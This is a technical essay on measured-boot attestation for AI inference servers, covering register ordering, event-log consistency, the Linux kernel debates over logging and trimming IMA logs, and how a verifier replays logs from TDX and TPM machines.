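A register's final value depends on the order of the extensions. Let a and b be the digests of the load events for adapters A and B. If the server loads A first, RTMR3 ends at H(H(0 || a) || b). If it loads B first, RTMR3 ends at H(H(0 || b) || a). The outer hash has different inputs in the two cases, so the final values differ unless those inputs collide under SHA-384.

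The hospital rarely cares which adapter loads first, because a server that has loaded both gives the same answers either way. Order does matter when one version of B replaces another, and some applications exist to prove the order of events. In the discussion of Xing's *[PATCH 0/4] tsm* (2025), Dan Middleton gave the example of an auction that has to prove whether a bid arrived before or after the close. Even when nobody cares about the order, the log has to list events in the order they reached the register, or replay will fail.

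### How many values one register can have

If n adapters each load exactly once, they can load in n! orders, and each order gives a different register value. The last column also counts VMs that have loaded only some of the adapters, or none.

| Adapters | Values after all have loaded | Values after any number have loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 326 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 9,864,101 |
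| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

For ten adapters, a verifier could still compute every value in advance in a few seconds. For twenty, a computer that performs a billion extensions per second would need at least 77 years. If each of ten adapters has two acceptable versions and the VM loads one version of each, there are 3.7 billion possible values. If the loader also records reloads, the number of possibilities has no upper limit.

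The hospital therefore can't keep a list of good register values for a service that loads adapters on demand. With the log, it only needs to keep one reference value for each acceptable version and replay the log once.

Bottomley made this argument about containers in the discussion of Ortiz's patches, calling the problem a "combinatoric explosion". Xing replied that the boot sequence, at least, is static, so a verifier can compare the boot registers with known values and ignore the log. Bottomley said that boot measurements vary too, and that Keylime's developers, who build an open-source attestation system, had learned early on that they needed to read the log. A tightly controlled VM image can avoid this variation during boot, but customers can still request adapters in any order.

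### How the log and the register get out of step

Recording a load means extending the register and adding the event to the log. TDX only extends the register, so software has to add the events to the log in the same order as the extensions.

#### Two workers record at once

Suppose one vLLM worker loads A while another loads B, and each extends the register before writing to the log:

| Step | Action | Extended so far | Log |
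|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1 extends with A's event | A | empty |
| 2 | Worker 2 extends with B's event | A, B | empty |
| 3 | Worker 2 logs B | A, B | B |
| 4 | Worker 1 logs A | A, B | B, A |

The log is complete and nobody has tampered with it, but it replays to the wrong value. Every later replay will fail too.

The hospital could try swapping neighbouring entries until the log replays to the value in the quote. This is safe, since only the true order produces that value. If a log of 100 entries has one swapped pair, the search takes at most 99 attempts. But if any number of separate pairs may have swapped, there are about 5.7 × 10²⁰ orders to try. The search can help an engineer find a bug in the loader, but a verifier can't rely on it.

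The Linux kernel's TDX driver holds a lock while it extends a register or fetches a report, so two workers can't disrupt each other's extensions. However, the lock doesn't cover a log that the workers keep themselves.

#### A loader dies between the steps

If the loader extends the register and crashes before it writes the log entry, the register includes an event that the log lacks. Replay will fail until somebody reconstructs the exact bytes of the missing event, including its scale and configuration digest.

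If the loader writes to the log first, a crash before it extends the register leaves an extra entry, for adapter A, at the end of the log. The hospital's replay reaches the quoted value one entry early, and the hospital can ignore the last entry. This no longer works once the loader restarts and records another adapter, B, because the log then lists both adapters but, of the two, the register includes only B.

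The loader can prevent this by comparing its log with the register when it restarts. If the register matches the log without its last entry, the loader extends the register with that entry before doing anything else. The repaired record may include a load that never finished, which is harmless if the hospital's rule is that the VM must never have loaded an unapproved adapter.

Logging first is therefore the better choice for an ordinary program. The loader still has to wait for both steps before using the adapter, because an intruder can delete the log entry without breaking replay until the register is extended.

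On TDX, a crash of the whole VM causes no mismatch between the log and the registers, because the registers return to zero when the host rebuilds the VM. The new VM only has to start a new log.

Linux can also use kexec to switch to a new kernel without restarting the machine, and a TPM's registers keep their values through the switch. IMA used to copy its log when root loaded the new kernel into memory, which can be long before the switch, so the copy could lack measurements made in between. A fix by Chen (2026), in *ima*, moves the copying to the switch itself.

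#### IMA's rule

IMA also adds each record to the log before extending the register. According to the IMA documentation, each append-extend pair is atomic with respect to the others, so the kernel finishes both steps for one file before starting the next. The log can contain records that a quote doesn't cover yet, but its records are always in the same order as the extends.

To get every record that a quote covers, an attester has to request the quote before reading the log. If it reads the log first, IMA may measure another file before the TPM signs the quote, and the attester's copy of the log will be missing that file's record.

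IMA keeps a single log even if its policy sends some measurements to a different PCR. The documentation warns against splitting the log, because a TPM quote contains one hash of all the selected registers. If each of two logs could have up to 20 extra records, the verifier might have to try 21 × 21 = 441 combinations to match that hash. With four logs, there could be 194,481 combinations. A TDX quote lists each register's value, so a verifier can check each log separately.

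### The kernel developers' dispute

Ordinary programs would get the same guarantee if the kernel kept a log for them. With the patches Ortiz posted in January 2024, a program would pass the kernel a digest and a register number, and the kernel would extend that register. The patches didn't include an event log, but it was on the to-do list.

Bottomley wanted the program to pass the log entry instead, and the kernel to extend the register and add the entry to its own log. He expected programs to make timing mistakes if they did the two steps separately. He also expected many programs to share a log, since neither a TPM nor TDX has enough registers to give each process its own. He argued that an interface that takes a log entry is no more complicated than one that takes a digest, and that the kernel should therefore offer the one that programs can't misuse.

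Dan Williams, who later submitted the interface to Torvalds, agreed. In his experience, kernel developers who trusted programs to use a loosely defined interface correctly usually found later that the kernel should have enforced more structure.

Sathyanarayanan also wanted the kernel to keep the log, but with Ortiz's interface unchanged and each platform's driver writing the entries. The driver could then have recorded only a digest, not the adapter's name or scale.

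Xing thought programs could solve the problem with `flock`, a Linux call that locks a file. A process would extend the register only while it held an exclusive lock on the log file. Xing accepted that a malicious process could hold the lock forever or corrupt the log, but he argued that such a process makes the VM untrustworthy anyway and that any sensible verifier would reject it. He also pointed out that the kernel's TPM driver keeps no log, since IMA maintains its own. Bottomley asked where the shared log file would be and who would own it.

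Xing is right that this failure is safe, because a corrupted log makes the hospital refuse the service. But a bug in an honest loader has the same result, and the hospital can't tell the two apart. `flock` only restricts processes that request the lock. Linux releases the lock when the process holding it terminates, so the next process may find a half-finished record and must be able to repair it. Bottomley's question is especially awkward for containers, which normally have separate filesystems, so the operator would have to give them all access to the same log file.

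Qinkun Bao objected to the delay. In August 2024, Bao wrote that a product based on Ortiz's patches was ready for release, and that RTMR3 was unused without them. Bao saw no reason for the logging problem to delay the patches for months, since the kernel's TPM interface didn't solve it either. Bao didn't oppose a log interface, but the product already kept its own log. Ortiz replied that he was working on a kernel log but had little time for it.

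By then, the developers were also divided over the log's format. The slides *Linux ABI for RTMR* sketched two designs, each with a different TCG format, in which the kernel takes an event, hashes it, extends the register and writes the log. Bottomley (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v2 4/4] tsm*, suggested IMA's format as a third option because the kernel already had code for it.

In September 2024, Xing's *[PATCH RFC 2/3] tsm* proposed a kernel log with a fourth format, in which each event is a line of text. This came closest to what Bottomley and Williams had asked for. A program would write its event to a file called `append_event`, and the kernel would do the following while holding a lock:

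1. Reserve memory for the log entry.
2. Hash the event and extend the register.
3. Copy the event into the reserved memory.

This design extends first but avoids the crash problem. The kernel finishes the operation even if somebody kills the program that requested it, and it can't run out of memory after the extension because it has already reserved the space.

Bottomley objected to the format because it was incompatible with almost every existing log. In the discussion of Xing's *[PATCH RFC 0/3] tsm* (2024), he proposed that each log should declare its own format, so that IMA and other software could keep theirs. Xing still wanted all applications to store events the same way.

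### What the kernel provides now

Xing dropped the log from the next version of the patches because there was no agreement on its format, according to the change list in Xing's *[PATCH RFC v3 0/2] tsm* (2024). Demand for the registers continued, and in February 2025 Dionna Glaze of Google wrote that the company wanted the interface for Confidential Space and its Kubernetes service.

Sathyanarayanan asked about the missing log again in March 2025, in the discussion of Xing's *[PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*. Xing answered that it was hard to define one format for all applications, and that the kernel didn't have to solve the problem. Bottomley replied that the interface wasn't much use without a log and that searching for a universal format was the mistake. He also warned that programs would struggle to keep the two steps close to atomic without the kernel's help.

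The Linux kernel gained the register files in May 2025, in time for version 6.16. Xing's nine patches added the files, TDX support and sample code, but no log. A kernel log does not appear to have followed. In August 2026, the sample code in a test version of Linux 7.2 still presented only registers.

This is the outcome Xing wanted in early 2024, but it came about mainly because nobody could agree on the format. The guest agent in dstack and the attestation agent in Confidential Containers now offer applications roughly what Bottomley asked the kernel for, although an agent, unlike the kernel, can stop running between the two steps.

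### Ways to manage the order

An operator can restrict the order of events, or let it vary and make sure that the log always matches the register.

| Method | Register values once A, B and C have loaded | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed load sequence | 1 | The VM loads every adapter, even if nobody needs it |
| One register per adapter | 1 in each register | TDX has too few registers |
| Marker at the end of boot | 6, but only 1 at the marker | Later loads can still come in any order |
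| Single measuring service | 6 | No adapter can load if the service stops |
| One event for a sorted manifest | 1 | The loader has to know the whole set in advance |

#### A fixed load sequence

The loader can load A, B and C in that order before the server accepts requests. RTMR3 can then have only four values instead of 16, even if the hospital asks for a quote halfway through. The loader can hash the three files in parallel as long as it extends the register in the agreed order. This works well for three adapters that are always in use. With hundreds, loading them all at startup would waste memory and delay the server, and one missing file would hold up every file after it.

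#### One register per purpose

If each adapter had its own register, loading A would never affect the value for B. Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated VMs, come closer to this than TDX does. In the discussion of Xing's September 2024 patches, Alexander Graf of Amazon said that the enclaves have 16 registers for customers, and that software can lock each one when done with it.

Xing proposed imitating extra registers on TDX. Each event in the real register's log would name a virtual register and give the digest for it. The verifier would replay the whole log against the real register and then calculate each virtual register's value. This would let IMA and the adapter loader share RTMR3, and the hospital could check IMA's log against IMA's virtual register.

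Bottomley disliked the extra layer because a verifier would need another tool before it could use the existing IMA tools. Virtual registers also don't remove the need to keep the real register's log in order. They are most useful when several applications have to share RTMR3 and each has its own verifier.

#### A marker at the end of boot

The `system-ready` event in dstack and the separator in Confidential Space mark the end of setup. TrenchBoot, a project that lets Linux use the TPM's dynamic launch, also inserts delimiter events into its log, according to Philipson and Smith, in *[PATCH v13 00/19] x86*.

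If boot events always come in the same order with the same contents, the hospital can replay the log up to the marker, compare the result with one reference value, and then examine only the later events individually. The marker has to go into the register as well as the log. Otherwise an intruder could move the marker past the load event for C, and a verifier that is less strict about boot events might accept C.

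#### A single measuring service

All workers can send their events to one service, which handles them one at a time. It logs the event, extends the register and only then tells the worker to continue. This reproduces IMA's rule without help from the kernel, and only one program needs code to recover from a crash. Events still arrive in an unpredictable order, but the log always lists them in the order they reached the register. The operator must make sure no other process can write to RTMR3.

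Control of a register sometimes passes from one program to another, as when firmware hands over to Linux. In the discussion of Ortiz's patches, Xing suggested starting each program's log with the register's current value. The verifier can then replay the first log and check that the second starts with the resulting value, though this works only if the programs take turns using the register.

#### One event for a sorted manifest

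The loader can list adapters A, B and C by name and digest in sorted order, as for a base model's files, and extend the register once with the hash of the list. The register's value then depends on which adapters are in the list, not the order in which they finished downloading. For ten adapters, this reduces the number of possible values from 3,628,800 to one, or to 1,024 if the VM may load any selection from the ten.

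The loader has to record the manifest in the register before the server uses any of the adapters, so this method doesn't suit loading on demand. The loader could record a new manifest after each load, but the sequence of manifests would again depend on the order in which the adapters were loaded. A VM that loaded A first would record {A}, then {A, B}, while one that loaded B first would record {B}, then {A, B}.

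An operator can combine these methods. In the running example, the loader could record the base model's many files in one sorted manifest, add a marker when setup is complete, and use a single service to record adapters A, B and C as customers ask for them. If the rest of the boot is predictable, the hospital needs one reference value for everything up to the marker and one for each adapter.

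## How fast the log grows and how it is trimmed

Each extension replaces RTMR3's old value, so the register stays 48 bytes long while its log grows. A new verifier needs every log entry since the register was last zero, so the log keeps growing until the machine restarts, unless something trims it.

According to the IMA documentation, a log recorded before the operating system starts may hold 50 events. IMA then adds about 5,000 records during boot under a reasonable policy, and its log can grow to 100,000 with use. A faulty policy that measures rapidly changing files, such as those in `/var/log`, can produce several hundred thousand records.

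An `ima-ng` record with a SHA-256 digest takes 87 bytes plus the length of the file's path. The path of adapter B's weight file has 41 characters, so the file's record takes 128 bytes. *Building Trust in Data for IoT Systems* (2024) measured a 132-kilobyte log of about 900 records, or about 147 bytes per record, on a Raspberry Pi 4 just after a restart. At that size, 5,000 records take 0.7 megabytes and 100,000 take 15 megabytes. The kernel needs somewhat more memory than this to hold them, but the amount is negligible on an AI server with hundreds of gigabytes.

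IMA's log usually grows more slowly over time because IMA doesn't record the same unchanged file twice, but files whose contents keep changing add new entries. Sugandhi (2023), in *[RFC V2] IMA Log Snapshotting Design Proposal*, lists rules that an operator may need but that make the log long, including rules for tmpfs, overlay filesystems and log files. A policy that measures every file vLLM reads also makes the log long. If vLLM rewrote and reread a temporary file every second, IMA would add 12.7 megabytes a day to the log. Machines that change kernels with kexec also carry over the old log instead of starting a new one.

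### The log of an adapter service

B's load event, with its three digests written out in full, takes 400 bytes. If the service loads A, B and C once each, their events take 1.2 kilobytes, and the log does not need trimming.

Reloads can change this. A service with hundreds of adapters and room for only a few of them in memory might load one every second. If the loader records every load, the log grows as follows:

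| Running time | Load events | Log size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86,400 | 34.6 MB |
| 30 days | 2.6 million | 1.04 GB |
| 1 year | 31.5 million | 12.6 GB |

If each of four GPU workers records its own event, the log is four times as large. It still fits easily on a disk, but sending it to clients is harder. If 1,000 clients each fetch the whole one-gigabyte log on day 30, the service sends about a terabyte. One client that fetches the whole log every hour for those 30 days downloads 374 gigabytes, because each fetch includes the old entries. A client that records how far it has checked needs only the new entries, about 1.4 megabytes an hour.

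A longer log also takes longer to check, although the time to verify the quote's signature stays the same. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which proposes TPM attestation to stop cheating in Linux games, timed this on a desktop with about 8,000 IMA records. Reading the log and building a hash tree over it took 12.2 seconds of a 15-second first attestation. Later attestations reused the earlier hashes, which cut this step to 0.18 seconds. The initial 12.2 seconds is about 1.5 milliseconds per record, far longer than a processor needs to hash a 150-byte record, so a better program could probably do it much faster.

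### Staging in Linux 7.2

Sugandhi rejected two simple ways to save kernel memory. If the kernel stopped adding records at some maximum size, an attacker could wait for the log to fill and then load anything. If the kernel deleted old records, the rest would no longer replay to the register's value, and attestation would fail until a full restart.

Linux 7.2 lets a program move IMA's records out of the kernel. Zohar (2026), in *[GIT PULL] integrity*, submitted the feature to Torvalds in June 2026, and the kernel came out on 16 August, according to Whittaker (2026), in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling*. The operator has to build the kernel with `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`, which is off by default because existing attestation software fails if records disappear from the kernel's log. Only a process with the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` privilege can remove records.

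Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* describes two methods. The first is staging with confirmation:

1. A program writes `A` to the file `binary_runtime_measurements_staged`. The kernel moves all its records to a separate list and starts an empty one for new measurements.
2. The program reads the staged records from the same file and saves them.
3. The program writes `D` to the file, and the kernel deletes the staged records.

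The kernel has to block new measurements only while it swaps the two lists, which takes very little time. If the program crashes before step 3, the records are still in the kernel. When the program restarts, it should replace its unfinished copy instead of adding to it, since a log with duplicated records won't replay.

With the second method, the program reads the ordinary log, chooses a number N and writes N to the ordinary log file. The kernel immediately deletes the first N records, with no confirmation step. Suppose the log has 5,010 records and the latest quote covers the first 5,000. The program can delete those 5,000 and leave the other ten in the kernel for the next quote. With the first method, all 5,010 leave the kernel, and the program has to keep the last ten for the next quote.

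The second method is riskier if two programs use it without coordinating. Both may read the log, choose N = 5,000 and request the deletion. If enough new records have arrived in the meantime, the second request deletes records that neither program has saved.

#### Who keeps the deleted records

The kernel keeps no copy of the deleted records. An attestation agent or a system service has to save them, join them in order and present the result as one complete log. The documentation advises keeping every record, even those one verifier has already checked, because another may need them. Sugandhi pointed out that tmpfs is a poor place to store them because it uses the same machine's memory and loses its contents in a restart.

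#### What happens on kexec

If the machine switches kernels with kexec between staging and deletion, the old kernel passes the staged records to the new one, followed by the newer records, and refuses any later request to delete the staged ones. Sassu (2026), in *[PATCH v7 09/12] ima*, explains that the program learns from this refusal that the new kernel will have the records, so it doesn't save them twice. Records that the program deleted earlier exist only in its own storage, which has to survive the switch.

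#### What happens to the table of known digests

By default, staging frees the contents of deleted records but keeps their digests in the table IMA uses to omit duplicates, so it frees only part of their memory.

The boot option `ima_flush_htable` removes the digests too, but only works with the staging-with-confirmation method. IMA can then repeat a record that it has already exported. When an operator restores an earlier adapter version, IMA normally doesn't record it again, but it does if a program has already staged and deleted the original record. Whether a new record appears therefore depends on when somebody last trimmed the log, so a verifier can't rely on it to identify the current version.

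### The dispute over the two methods

In late 2025, Microsoft engineers proposed that the kernel trim its log and save the register value at that point. A verifier could then start from this value and replay only the remaining records. Sassu objected that verifiers can't trust a starting value stored in the system they are checking. An attacker who controls the kernel could delete the record of the attack and move the starting value past it. Lumen (2025), in *[RFC v1 0/1] Implement IMA Event Log Trimming*, agreed that a verifier needs either the whole log since boot or a trusted source outside the machine. He still saw some use in the stored value, because any program could use it to check that the remaining records lead to the current register value.

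Bottomley (2025), in *[PATCH 1/1] IMA event log trimming*, also wanted to keep such values in the kernel, partly to help detect trimming meant to hide records. He expected software to request a quote, verify the log and then trim exactly up to the quoted value. Sassu replied in the same thread that only the TPM can be trusted to protect the log's integrity, so it makes no difference whether the kernel or an ordinary program stores the records. He thought the kernel should buffer the records and get rid of them as quickly as possible. Bottomley answered that keeping the log in two places makes errors more likely, and that Linux distributions would have to agree on where the saved part goes.

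By then the Microsoft engineers had moved to a simpler design that deletes the first N records. Lumen (2025), in *[RFC][PATCH] ima*, argued that it needed less kernel code than staging, and that staging could lose records if kexec happened before a program had copied them. Sassu's final version fixed that problem by passing the staged records on. Zohar later favoured staging, but had earlier written in *[RFC][PATCH v2] ima* that its benefit was unclear.

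The argument resumed in May 2026, in the discussion of Sassu's *[PATCH v5 00/13] ima*. Steven Chen wanted to drop staging with confirmation because deleting N records needed about half as much code, held the kernel's lock for less time and didn't create a second list. Lakshmi Ramasubramanian agreed, and explained that the program would send the quote and the log to the verifier, wait for its approval and then delete the approved records. Sassu was happy to support deleting N records but said it didn't suit his own use, so he asked for both methods.

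Zohar objected that such precise deletion was necessary only if nobody was saving the records, whereas the feature was meant to free kernel memory without breaking attestation. She called deleting N records a concession, not the recommended solution, but she submitted both methods a month later.

Chen's technical points are reasonable, but the procedure Ramasubramanian described works only for the verifier that gave its approval. If a second hospital starts using the service next month, it has no reason to rely on the first hospital's approval, so it needs the deleted records. A program can save the records with either method, and whether somebody did so matters much more to the second hospital than which command deleted them.

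### Whether the log is as safe outside the kernel

The kernel documentation says that storing the log elsewhere is not a security problem if the log is saved properly, because the TPM protects its integrity. This is true of changes to the log, because replay exposes them.

The TPM can't prevent records from being lost, though. If the operator's disk fails and the first 5,000 records are lost, a new verifier can't replay the log from the beginning to reproduce the quoted register value, even though the register and all the later records are intact. A verifier that had already checked the lost records and saved the resulting register value can continue from there.

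Guessing the missing records works only for short, predictable gaps. If the hospital knows that each missing record is one of 100 possible load events, three missing records leave a million possible sequences. It can try them all if few entries follow the gap, since it has to replay those entries for each guess. Ten missing records leave 10²⁰ sequences, which is too many to try.

Moving the log has other costs:

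- **The host can destroy it.** The kernel's copy is in the VM's protected memory, while a saved copy is usually on a disk that the host controls. The host can stop the VM anyway, but deleting the log is less conspicuous and lasts until a restart.
- **The host may be able to read it.** File names can reveal which customers have their own adapters. The operator can prevent this by encrypting the saved log.
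- **An intruder with root access can delete evidence.** Before staging, the intruder had to compromise the kernel itself to remove a record from its log. With staging enabled, one command is enough. The hospital will refuse the service, but may never learn what the intruder loaded.
- **Failures are harder to diagnose.** Lumen noted in the 2025 thread that a failed replay doesn't show whether somebody trimmed the log unexpectedly, altered it or extended the register without an entry. He asked for a count of the trimmed records or the register value at the last trim. The documentation of the merged feature mentions neither.

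An operator can reduce these risks by copying the saved log to a second location outside the host's control, such as an archive that the hospital runs. Verifiers have to trust the archive only to keep the records, not to leave them unaltered. Numbering the records also lets a verifier tell which ones are missing from a copy. Mao and Chang do this in their monitor for AMD machines, and a loader could number its load events too.

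For most AI services, it is easiest to leave staging off. A 15-megabyte IMA log is too small to justify these drawbacks on a large server. If the log is growing much faster, the operator should first look for a rule that measures temporary files. Staging also doesn't help with the loader's own RTMR3 log, which the kernel doesn't keep.

### Other ways to limit the log

The loader can also produce fewer entries in the first place. Every method of doing this hides something from the verifier:

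| Method | Size of the log | What the verifier can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Record only new events | One entry per distinct event | Reloads, and which version is in use |
| Record a signed manifest | One entry per manifest | Which of the listed adapters loaded, and when |
| Record one Merkle root per batch | One entry per batch | The individual loads, unless the service supplies them |
| Restart every day | At most one day's entries | Everything before the restart |
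| Overwrite the oldest entries | A fixed maximum | Anything overwritten before the verifier collected it |

#### Only new events

The loader can keep a list of the events it has recorded and skip repeats. The service that loads an adapter every second then has a log of a few hundred entries. This is enough for a hospital to check its rule that the VM must never have loaded an unapproved adapter.

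The loader has to compare whole events, not just the weights digests. Otherwise, it could record adapter B once with a scale of 2 and then load it with a scale of zero without adding a new entry. It still has to hash the adapter on every load to check that the bytes haven't changed.

#### A signed manifest

The adapters' owner can sign a list of approved digests, and the loader can record the list once and refuse to load any adapter that isn't on it. A list of 1,000 SHA-384 digests takes 48 kilobytes. Unlike a list in the boot image, this one can be changed without a restart, and each change adds one entry to the log. The hospital has to approve every adapter on the list, including those that never load, and trust the loader to enforce the list. A doctor can't tell from the log whether adapter B was in use on a particular day.

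#### A Merkle root

The loader can combine many events into one register extension by building a hash tree (Merkle tree) over them, as fs-verity does over a file's blocks, and recording only the root. *AQUAREUM* (2020), a design for a tamper-evident ledger, uses Merkle trees to keep proofs of membership short. To prove that an item is in the tree, the service supplies only the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root. For 86,400 load events, that is at most 17 hashes, or 816 bytes, instead of the full 34.6-megabyte log.

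Such a proof can convince the hospital that the VM loaded B. But it doesn't show that every other event in the tree is acceptable, so a hospital that forbids unapproved adapters still has to see all 86,400 events.

The hospital could have a third party it trusts check the events. *Secure Operations on Tree-Formed Verification Data* (2010) proposes a TPM whose registers hold the roots of hash trees, and a third party that certifies parts of a tree. A verifier can then accept a certified part without seeing its contents. *Tree-formed Verification Data for Trusted Platforms* (2010) implements the necessary command in a TPM emulator and tests it with up to 524,288 measurements. TDX registers support only the ordinary extend operation, so a loader would have to build the tree itself and extend RTMR3 with the root.

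Batching also delays loading. If the loader collects events for a minute before it extends the register, an adapter that arrives at the start of that minute can't be loaded until the end, because it must be measured before it is used.

The tree can grow from one batch to the next. *SafetyPin* (2020), a design for encrypted backups, keeps its log in a tree and can prove that a new root covers all the old entries plus the new ones. The proof covers each new entry separately, so it is short only if there are few of them.

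#### Overwriting old entries

*ERASMUS* (2017), a design for devices that run unattended, stores each device's measurements in a circular buffer that holds n of them. The device measures itself at a fixed interval T and authenticates each measurement separately with a key, so a verifier can check one without the others. The verifier has to collect the measurements at least once every n × T, or new ones will overwrite those it hasn't seen.

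Dropping old entries doesn't work with a register alone, because replay needs every entry. A loader could instead sign each event separately, but it records loads when customers request adapters, not at a fixed interval. An intruder who had loaded adapter C could therefore request A and B repeatedly until their events pushed C's out of the buffer.

#### Restarting the VM

Each rebuild of a TDX machine starts a new log. At one event per second, a daily rebuild keeps the log below 34.6 megabytes, but the service has to load and hash its base model again each time. A kexec isn't enough to start a new log because it doesn't reset a TPM's registers.

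The restart hides yesterday's load of C, but it also removes C from memory, so C can affect today's answers only through something it left on a disk. After the restart, nobody can get a new quote covering yesterday's answers, because that VM no longer exists. A hospital that may later need to show which adapters handled its patients' notes therefore has to save a quote and the matching log before each restart.

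## How a verifier replays the log and what a match proves

The hospital now has a quote and an event log, and must decide whether to send its patient notes. Replay shows which log entries the quote covers. The hospital must still check those entries against its own rules, because an authentic log can contain an unapproved adapter.

### The procedure

Suppose the service runs on TDX and its loader records adapters in RTMR3. The hospital's verifier then does the following:

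1. It checks the quote's signature and the certificates behind it, and rejects a VM in debug mode.
2. It checks that the quote contains the nonce it sent.
3. It compares the launch measurement and RTMR0 to RTMR2 with reference values, to establish that the VM booted software the hospital accepts.
4. It replays the log for RTMR3 until it reaches the value in the quote.
5. It sets aside any later entries and judges every entry up to that point.

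Step 4 works like this, if each entry is the exact text of a load event:

```
R = 48 zero bytes
n = 0
while R != quoted RTMR3:
    if the log has no entry n: reject
    d = SHA384(entry n)
    R = SHA384(R || d)
    n = n + 1
entries 0 to n-1 are covered by the quote
```

The first comparison comes before the first entry, so a VM that has recorded nothing passes with an empty list.

Replay needs two changes for a TPM. Most PCRs start at zero, but PCRs 17 to 22 start with every bit set to one. Also, a TPM quote contains one hash of all the selected PCRs, so the verifier has to recompute that hash after each entry and compare it with the quote.

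Step 1 is easy to get wrong. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found in mid-2025 that dcap-qvl, the library dstack uses to verify quotes, didn't check Intel's lists of revoked certificates. According to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026), the library also didn't require a check of the quoting component's identity, so a verifier could accept a quote from an unauthorised one. Until the developers fixed both problems, a replayed log could match a register value from a quote that the verifier should have rejected.

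#### A quote taken while C is loading

The two-digit toy rule from earlier shows why the verifier stops at the quoted value. The server has loaded B (digest 41) and then A (digest 17), so RTMR3 is 62. It now starts to load C (digest 25). The loader adds C's event to the log, but the TDX module captures the register values for the hospital's quote before the loader can extend RTMR3. The hospital receives a quote with the value 62 and a log with the entries 41, 17 and 25.

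| Entries replayed | Register value | Equal to the quote? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 00 | No |
| B | 32 | No |
| B, A | 62 | Yes |

The verifier accepts B and A as covered and sets C aside. The IMA documentation recommends the same treatment for IMA's log and says that extra events aren't a failure.

Some verifiers replay the whole log and compare only the final value. In this example, joining 62 and 25 gives 6,225, whose square leaves a remainder of 95, so such a verifier would reject an honest service. Intel's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) event logs* (2024) describes this rule for boot logs, where it works well because the firmware has stopped measuring by the time anyone requests a quote. If the log is still growing, the client would have to try again.

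The entry for C is not yet protected, so whoever delivers the log could have invented it or removed a real one. The hospital can't treat the entry as evidence that C is loading, but it shouldn't ignore it. If the loader works correctly, C was not in use when the TDX module captured the registers. C may be in use a second later, so a hospital that forbids it should hold back its notes and request another quote.

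### Checking only the new entries

A verifier doesn't have to replay entries it has already checked, because software can only add to the log until the register returns to its starting value. After a successful check, the verifier stores the register value and the number of entries it covers. The IMA documentation recommends this design and calls the verified value of PCR 10 the verifier's state.

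In the example, the hospital stores the value 62 and the entry count, 2. Ten minutes later, a new quote contains 95. The hospital requests the entries after the second, receives C's event and replays it, which changes the value from 62 to 95. It now knows that the VM has recorded only C since the last check.

The stored value must come from the hospital's own check, not from the VM.

A hospital that has never checked the service still needs the whole log, so the Linux kernel documentation leaves the choice of starting point to the verifier. An agent in the VM can replay the records to find the one that produces the quoted value, send everything up to that record and keep the rest for the next request. The verifier repeats the replay, so it rejects the log if the agent picks the wrong record.

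Two complications remain:

If the VM has restarted, RTMR3 starts again from zero, and replay from the stored value normally fails. The hospital should then fetch the complete new log and replay it from zero. If the new VM has loaded the same adapters in the same order, its register can reach 62 again, and the hospital won't notice the restart. The hospital's judgement of B and A still holds, but it can't conclude that the VM ran without interruption. The loader can make restarts visible by recording a random number as its first event after each boot.

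The hospital should keep a list of the distinct events it has accepted and check the whole list against its rules whenever they change. Suppose it approves B in March and learns in April that B gives dangerous advice. If it has kept only the value 62, it can't tell whether this VM ever loaded B. For a service with a few hundred adapters, the list takes perhaps 100 kilobytes.

### Three log formats

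The loader's log has one line of text per event, but the logs for the boot registers and IMA have their own formats. A verifier that checks those logs has to parse binary data from a machine it doesn't trust yet.

TCG designed the firmware log format for the short period before the operating system starts. Its first record is a header. In a log parser for the open-source project Trusted Firmware, Mutai (2025) describes the header's fixed parts: register 0, the type `EV_NO_ACTION` and 20 zero bytes in place of a digest. The rest of the header lists the hash functions in use, and the verifier needs this list to know how long each later record's digests are.

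Microsoft's *TPM Replay Event Log Documentation* notes that `EV_NO_ACTION` records contain information that the firmware doesn't extend into a register. The verifier has to skip them during replay. An intruder can add any number of them without affecting the result, so a match doesn't prove that their contents are genuine.

In the IMA format, the digest covers the template data but not the register number, the template's name or the record's length. TCG warns that these unprotected fields need careful parsing. An intruder might, for example, change the template's name so that the verifier interprets the protected bytes by the wrong rules. The verifier should accept only the templates it expects and check that the fields fill the record exactly.

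Some of the protected bytes are lengths, which IMA writes in the byte order of the machine that produced the log. A verifier on a machine with a different byte order has to hash them without converting them. IMA's log can also contain records that never reached a register, because a policy rule can specify a register number the TPM doesn't have.

The **Canonical Event Log**, a TCG format, can wrap records from the other two formats. In the 2020 draft of version 1.0, each record has four fields: a record number, a register number, the digests and the content. The firmware format needs no record numbers because its records sit next to each other in memory. An operating system may export its records one at a time, so a verifier can use the numbers to tell which are missing.

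The draft divides a record's content into critical data, which the verifier must be able to check, and informative data, such as a version name that helps the verifier find the right reference value. Anyone can alter informative data that the digest doesn't cover. If the verifier uses a version name to look up a digest, an altered name should at worst make the lookup fail, and the verifier must never accept an entry because of its name.

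One record in the draft marks the end of the firmware's events, but software doesn't extend a register with it, so a verifier can't rely on its position.

| | Firmware | IMA | Canonical Event Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the log shows the order | Position in memory | Position in the list | A number for each record, counted separately for each register |
| Digests in a record | One per bank | Normally SHA-1 only | One per bank |
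| What a digest covers | Depends on the event type | The template data | Depends on the content type |
| What the verifier must know first | The hash functions in the header | The template and the byte order | The encoding and the content type |

The Trusted Computing Group published version 1.1 of the canonical event log format in October 2025. Converting a log to this format gives the verifier one outer structure to parse, but the verifier still has to recover the original bytes to recompute each digest.

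### Registers that the main log can't explain

A verifier may parse a log correctly and still fail because some entries are in another file. Lacko and Švenda found this on current Linux systems with their tool, TPMSpy.

The researchers ran each system in a virtual machine with a software TPM and placed TPMSpy between the two, where it copied every command and passed it on to the TPM. They then compared the copied commands with the event log from inside the VM. Because TPMSpy runs outside the VM, it doesn't depend on the software under test, but its record is trustworthy only if the host and the software TPM are.

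The researchers tested systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. For each version, they booted NixOS, a Linux distribution, 1,000 times to look for changes in the order or values of the measurements. They also captured measurements from Ubuntu 24, Fedora 41 to 43 and Windows 11.

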